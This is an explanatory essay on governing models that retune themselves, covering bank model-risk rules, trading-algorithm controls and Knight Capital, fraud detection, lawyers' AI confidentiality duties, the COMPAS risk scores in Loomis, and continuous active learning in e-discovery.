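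Recalibrating a model means refitting its settings to recent data. In *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to comments on the draft, the PRA says it expects firms to manage the risk that, as with bio-creep, small recalibrations build up into a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a lender's model recalibrates every working day, shifting the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points each time. The lender runs a full test whenever an update shifts the rate by two points or more. If the shifts all go the same way, the approval rate will have moved by 25 points after 250 working days without triggering a single test. If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, they mostly cancel out, and the typical movement over the year is only

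0.1 × √250 ≈ 1.6 points.

To tell these cases apart, the lender has to compare each version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the previous day's. If the shifts all go the same way, the lender would then have to run a full test every 20 working days, or about 12 times a year.

The draft had contained a separate clause on models that recalibrate dynamically. Some firms objected that automatically rerunning performance tests for such models would take too much computing and might be impractical for some types, such as those used in algorithmic trading or pricing. The objection has some force. If a pricing model refits itself to market prices every minute for eight hours, and a full set of tests takes ten minutes of computing, then testing every version would take 80 hours of computing for each day of trading.

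The PRA responded by merging the separate clause into the general one on model changes, which already covered the build-up of small changes. This seems to leave firms more freedom over how to check their models, while they remain responsible for noticing when small changes have added up. That looks like a sensible compromise for a pricing model, which a firm can check against market prices throughout the day, but it is more worrying for a loan model, which has no such quick check.

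SS1/23 also clarifies accountability by having each firm give one or more senior managers overall responsibility for how it manages model risk. They remain accountable even if they delegate the work. A manager can take responsibility for a self-tuning model without seeing every version, but she will want good evidence that the updating method works.

The firms that commented on the draft broadly agreed that the PRA's principles were sufficient for AI, but warned that models designed to change often are harder to oversee and review.

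### Trading: limits that work on every version

A trading model can be out of date within minutes, so the case for fast adaptation is stronger in trading than in lending. But a trading program can be fast without tuning itself, because a fixed rule can react to thousands of price changes a second.

The EU's main rules on testing trading algorithms, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have applied since January 2018. A firm must test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and keep the tests separate from live trading. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on things such as order value, position size and the number of markets the algorithm can reach. Once trading starts, the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds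 of a problem.

Firms must also record when they made each material change to their trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. A firm whose algorithm retunes itself overnight could name the people who built and approved the updating method, but nobody would have approved that night's change. The regulation doesn't define a "substantial" update, so the firm has to decide whether a night's retuning counts as one. If it decides that each night's change is too small to count, it runs into the same problem that worries the PRA.

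Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show why these rules put so much weight on limits and emergency stops. People wrote the software change that led to the losses and installed it by hand; the software did not tune itself. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. On the eighth, the new instructions activated an old function that could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

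On the morning of 1 August, while handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that average rate, even if an alert had come after five seconds, Knight would already have lost about $850,000.

Knight had some of the controls that banks listed for self-updating models, but those controls failed. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed those messages as alerts. Staff then tried a kind of rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. A rollback is safe only if the older version still works with everything else that has changed.

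A firm-wide limit on the value of positions could have stopped the trading before anyone understood the fault. Such a limit works the same way whichever version of an algorithm is running, so it suits one that changes often. Lenders can similarly cap their losses on bad loans by limiting how much a new version of a model may lend, but they can't easily cap the harm from wrongful refusals.

### Fraud models need speed, but their labels arrive late

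Fraud detection seems well suited to self-tuning, because criminals change their methods once a bank learns to block them. According to the Bank Policy Institute's letter, fixed rules struggle to keep up, while machine-learning models can spot payments that don't fit a customer's usual pattern. The letter doesn't say how often banks retrain these models, and banks have good reason not to publish a figure, since criminals could use it to estimate how long a new trick might work. "Real-time" fraud detection means that the model scores each payment as it happens, though the model may be months old.

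Retraining every night has a drawback, because the bank learns about different frauds at different speeds. Suppose criminals attempt 100 fraudulent card payments in a day. The model flags 70, and staff confirm them within a day by contacting the customers. The other 30 go through, and customers report 10 within a week and the remaining 20 over the next two months, as they read their statements.

A model retrained that night would train on the 70 frauds it could already recognise and treat the other 30 as legitimate payments. If most of those 30 used a new method, the model would learn to classify that method as normal. Waiting a week would correct only ten of the 30 labels. The bank could instead leave recent unflagged payments out of the training data, or contact a random sample of customers to find some of the missed frauds sooner.

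Constant updating worked well in the replays of network attacks described earlier, but the researchers had the correct labels for that traffic, and a bank doesn't yet have correct labels for its transactions when a fraud happens.

A fraud model's mistakes are often easier to correct than a wrongful refusal of credit. A customer whose card payment fails can often confirm by text message that it was genuine, which also gives the model a correct label within minutes. A bank could reasonably let software adjust the threshold for sending these messages within fixed limits, but require a person to approve any change that lets the model freeze accounts.

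The distinction between fraud and credit no longer holds when a lender runs loan applications through a fraud filter. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that automatically rejects an applicant because of a particular factor in her record must tell her what that factor was. If a filter that retunes itself every night rejects her before the credit model scores her, the lender needs the same records for the filter as for the credit model, including which version rejected her.

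## Legal work and courts: confidentiality, consistency and review

A lawyer has to keep each client's secrets from the firm's other clients, a court should treat like cases alike, and an appeal court needs a record of what the lower court relied on. An AI tool that tunes itself can interfere with all three, even if every update makes it more accurate.

### One client's secrets in another client's draft

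Suppose a law firm's drafting assistant learns from the documents its lawyers upload. One team advises a company that is privately willing to pay up to $40 million for a supplier. Later, another team is selling a similar business and asks the assistant for a typical price clause. The assistant suggests $40 million, with an unusual condition copied from the first deal. The second team may not realise that the clause came from another client's file.

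Models can store training text exactly. A guide from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, describes an experiment in which researchers recovered personal details word for word from an early OpenAI model, although the details appeared in only one training document. The researchers were looking for such leaks, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary use would cause one. The guide's general rule is that lawyers should not send confidential information to a tool that may use it for training.

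The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, addressed self-learning tools in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Many of these tools could reveal information about a client's case in their answers, directly or indirectly, so a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering it, as Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* explains. A standard sentence in the firm's engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk. The opinion applies even to a tool that only one firm uses, since lawyers in the same firm may act for clients who should not learn each other's confidential information.

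ABA opinions don't bind state bars or courts. Florida's earlier Opinion 24-1 recommends that lawyers get consent before using any outside generative AI program if doing so would disclose confidential information, whether or not the program learns from it.

Client consent works poorly for a tool that keeps learning from the documents it handles. A client who agrees to let the tool learn from her documents can't know who will use it later. If she withdraws consent, the firm can delete the documents, but it can't easily remove their influence on the model's weights.

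The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026; dated to May by Dent, 2026, in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*) also requires informed consent where a tool poses material risks to confidentiality. It tells lawyers not to rely on a vendor's general marketing assurances and warns that AI agents with access to a firm's email and client files may disclose information across matters. This can happen even when the model's weights are frozen, if the agent searches every client's files or keeps one memory for all of them. A firm therefore has to separate its clients' data as well as stop the model from training on it.

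### Checking the output is a separate duty

Most of the guidance since 2024 concerns errors in what AI tools produce, especially citations to cases that don't exist. Lawyers can catch these by looking up every citation, but this doesn't protect confidentiality, because the model may already have been trained on the client's secrets. Preventing a tool from learning from its users also doesn't stop it from inventing cases.

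Bars increasingly list these duties separately. Opinion 705 of the Texas ethics committee, from early 2025, tells lawyers to ensure that a tool doesn't endanger confidential information and to verify its answers, according to Internet For Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)*. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines for verification, confidentiality, conflicts of interest, and the supervision of vendors and automated systems. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts the old ones in a new setting.

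California comes closest to requiring lawyers to keep track of changes in their AI tools. Its guidance expects them to reassess a tool's abilities and risks periodically, because updates alter AI systems over time. It sets no interval, but if a tool changed every night, the assessment would soon be out of date, as would a bank's validation of a credit model that changed that often.

Other new rules limit what software may do for a lawyer. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a proposed Florida Bar opinion would prohibit AI agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgement. California's guidance forbids lawyers from letting an agent file court documents on its own. These limits apply equally to fixed agents and to those that rewrite their own instructions.

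US federal judges received similar guidance in July 2025, telling them not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check whatever it generates. The courts did not publish the guidance, but described it in a letter to a senator after two judges admitted that AI had contributed to faulty court documents. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that the judiciary's AI task force has made 30 recommendations and expects to produce more guidance within a year. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* from October 2026 allows AI to support court work but not to replace judges' decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*.

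The consent rule in Opinion 512 is the part of this guidance most relevant to self-tuning, and it concerns where a client's information goes. A vendor can promise never to train on clients' data, satisfy that rule, and still replace the model without telling the firm.

### The same record, a different score

Suppose the police arrest two men of the same age, with identical criminal records, for the same burglary. The court hears one case on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and its risk software retunes itself in between. The first man scores 6 out of 10 and goes home. The second scores 7, the level at which the software recommends detention. Tuesday's version may be more accurate, but the second man's lawyer will object that her client differs from the first man only in the date of his hearing.

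Scores would also differ before and after a scheduled release. But everyone would know the date of the change, as they do when a legislature amends a sentencing law, and a court could decide in advance how to handle cases pending on that date.

Keeping the same version of a model doesn't always make its outputs consistent. California's guidance notes that generative AI may give "probabilistic, not deterministic" outputs, so the same model can answer the same question differently. A simple risk score with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, but it can consistently treat similar defendants badly.

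An appeal court also needs the kind of records a lender needs to explain a refused loan, along with whatever the judge saw. These records don't help much if the developer keeps the software's weights secret, because the defendant can check his own answers but not how the software used them.

### State v. Loomis and scores that go out of date

That was part of the dispute in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis objected to the use of COMPAS at his sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that he could verify his answers to 21 questions about his criminal history, but not how the tool weighed them.

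The court let judges consider the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It also required officials to give sentencing judges several warnings, which the document-review company CloudNine lists:

- The developer has treated COMPAS as proprietary and so has not disclosed how it weighs the factors.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study to validate it on people in Wisconsin.
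- Some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Risk tools "must be constantly monitored and re-normed for accuracy" because populations change.

Re-norming means comparing scores with those of a newer reference group. If the people coming before the courts have changed, answers that once put a defendant above 70% of the group might now put him above only 55%. Re-norming can leave the questions and their weights unchanged, so a developer can do it offline.

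Revalidation checks what later happened to the people who received each score. Suppose that when a state adopted its tool, 400 of every 1,000 people it rated high-risk were rearrested within a year of release. Ten years later, a new study follows another 1,000 people rated high-risk and finds that 250 were rearrested. The study's sampling error is under three percentage points either way, so the rate has almost certainly fallen. A judge who still reads "high" as a 40% risk is using an outdated figure to decide whom to jail.

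The same calculation for a small county gives a good reason to keep scores fixed between such studies. If the county released 40 high-risk people in a year, ten might be rearrested. That is also 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 41%, so the county couldn't rule out that nothing had changed. Software that retuned itself to each month's rearrests would mostly be adjusting to random variation. It would also have no rearrest data on the people whom judges had detained because of their scores.

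Even so, a risk score should not be left unchecked for a decade. Wisconsin's courts were using COMPAS before anyone had validated it locally, and the state supreme court responded with a warning but set no deadline for a validation study. A judge who reads that the tool needs constant monitoring still doesn't know whether anyone has been monitoring it, or whether a "high" score now means a 40% or a 25% chance of reoffending.

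### The model that lawyers retrain all day

Litigation also supplies the main counterexample to the caution in this field. In a US lawsuit, each side can ask the other for relevant documents, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. For more than a decade, lawyers have done this with software that retrains itself while they work. The method is called continuous active learning, and it goes like this:

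1. Lawyers run a keyword search and label a first batch of the results as relevant or not.
2. The software trains a model on those labels and scores every unread document by how likely it is to be relevant.
3. Lawyers read and label the documents with the highest scores.
4. The software discards the model, trains a new one on all the labels so far, and goes back to the second step. The lawyers stop when the batches contain too few relevant documents to justify more reading.

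Nobody approves the new models, so this is online self-tuning. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared it with two methods that train a model for a while and then freeze it. One trains on randomly chosen documents, and the other has lawyers label the documents the model is least sure about. This is the closest the legal field has to a controlled comparison of a learning system with a fixed one.

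They simulated eight searches, four adapted from a public research exercise and four from real legal matters, in collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. Between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant. For each method, they counted how many documents lawyers would have to read to find 75% of the relevant ones. The table gives the totals for all eight searches.

| Training method | Frozen after 2,000 documents | Frozen after 8,000 | Frozen at the best moment, chosen with hindsight |
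|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 1,663,000 | 652,000 | 365,000 |
| Documents the model is unsure about | 763,000 | 133,000 | 83,000 |

Continuous active learning required reading 75,000 documents. The better of the two frozen methods came close to that only when the freezing point was chosen with hindsight, and lawyers who froze the model too early would have had to read ten times as much. Constant retraining was better than that method mainly because nobody had to guess when the model was good enough.

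The simulated reviewer made mistakes but always gave the same document the same label, which real lawyers don't always do. Cormack and Grossman also developed continuous active learning, so they had a stake in the result. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a later version in which they removed the settings that users had to adjust for each search. This version needs only a short query or one relevant document to start, and then the lawyers' labels.

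A loop like this could narrow the search, because it shows lawyers documents similar to those they have already marked as relevant. In one of the eight searches, starting from 1,000 random documents instead of a keyword search gave the software only two relevant examples, and the lawyers would have had to read 637,000 documents to find 75% of the relevant ones. Cormack and Grossman find it hard to imagine that a bias in the first batch would usually last through the whole process. Lawyers can check this by sampling the documents left unread.

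Courts accepted machine learning for document review early. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) cites two New York rulings, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012 and *Rio Tinto v. Vale* in 2015. Grossman and Cormack quote the *Rio Tinto* judge, who wrote that the choice of first documents matters much less when the software keeps learning. They report that courts in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have also approved review with machine learning.

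### Testing the pile that nobody read

Before a company hands over its documents, its lawyers estimate recall, the share of all the relevant documents that they have found. Suppose they have found 22,500 and the software has left 500,000 unread. They draw a random sample of 2,000 from the unread pile, read it, and find ten relevant documents. That is 0.5%, which implies

0.005 × 500,000 = 2,500 missed documents,

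so the estimated recall is

22,500 ÷ (22,500 + 2,500) = 90%.

An estimate based on only ten relevant documents is imprecise. With 95% confidence, the true share of relevant documents in the pile lies between about 0.24% and 0.92%, or between 1,200 and 4,600 missed documents. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyers labelled everything they read correctly. If they read and rejected another 40,000 documents, and 5% of those were in fact relevant, that would add 2,000 missed documents and lower recall to 83%, even if the sample estimate was exactly right. No sample of the unread documents would reveal these 2,000, because the lawyers had already read them.

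ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a more extreme hypothetical example, in which recall falls from 76% to 37% once the check includes documents that people have already read. It also cites a real review in which recall was 91% on the narrower check and 55% on the fuller one. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation in April 2025, a US judge rejected a company's plan to sample only the unread documents and ordered samples from the whole collection. The court in litigation against Uber did the same. The article's arithmetic is sound, though its author has advised plaintiffs in both disputes, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter checks.

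In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, reviewers used active learning on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry, and the usual check of the unread pile put recall at 100%. A legal expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing the reviewers' labels, and found 73 relevant ones. Measured against his labels, recall was 64%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026) report in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the software showed reviewers about 97% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, but the reviewers rejected about a third of them. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that each wrong rejection also went back into the training data, so the model was trained on the mistake and the standard check couldn't detect it.

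"Mistake" may be too strong a word for some of these. The expert and the reviewers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called relevant. In other studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, professional reviewers agreed with each other on 16% to 35%, and one archivist who labelled the same documents twice agreed with himself on 60% to 81%. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues report in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that trained barristers in a large Irish case also showed odd patterns that could have affected the results. Human labels keep the software tied to somebody's judgement, but a different lawyer's labels might have led it to a different set of documents.

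### Language models and a return to fixed versions

Lawyers have begun to use language models for document review. Instead of labeling thousands of examples, they can give the model the written instructions that human reviewers would have followed. *Beyond the Bar* tested this with two versions of GPT-4 in a live legal matter. If the results are poor, lawyers revise the instructions and run the model again, which is offline tuning. This makes the newest method closer to a fixed version than the method it may replace.

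In the Redgrave study, a language-model tool found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. The team of 24 reviewers spent 1,123 hours and found 64%. The expert's sample was small, so the true figures could range from 78% to 94% for the tool and from 52% to 75% for the team.

Cormack and Grossman object that the two methods weren't doing the same task, because the reviewers could overrule the active-learning software but not the language model. When they let the reviewers make the final decisions for both methods, active learning found 64% and the language model just under 60%. When the software's decisions were final, active learning found 97% and the language model 88%, though active learning reached 97% by treating about three-quarters of the collection as relevant. A variant of their own method, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels, did about as well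 as the language model and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer.

This was one case with one set of instructions. The standard also changed when the expert read the language model's reasoning and decided that ten documents he had first marked as irrelevant were relevant. Cameron notes that nobody can tell whether the reasoning corrected his mistakes or only persuaded him. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn knew of no ruling that generative AI is a reasonable way to decide which documents are relevant.

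### Why lawyers accept this loop

Continuous active learning in document review avoids most of the dangers of self-tuning elsewhere in law. The model learns from one case and is used only for that case, so it can't carry one client's confidential information to another. A lawyer labels a document within minutes of the model's prediction, and that label is the decision about the document. A bail score can't be checked that quickly. Retraining changes the order in which lawyers read documents, so a bad update mostly wastes a few hours of their time.

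The lawyers also test the result before anyone relies on it. They can judge the whole search at the end without approving each of the hundred or so models that contributed to it, and if the test goes badly, they can read more documents. Unlike a patient or a child using a tutoring app, they also face an opponent whose lawyers have a strong incentive to look for gaps and can ask a judge to order a better test, as the plaintiffs did in the insulin case.

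These protections depend on how people use the method. If a vendor kept the trained model and started the next client's search with it, the lawyers would have fewer documents to label at the beginning but would need the first client's informed consent.
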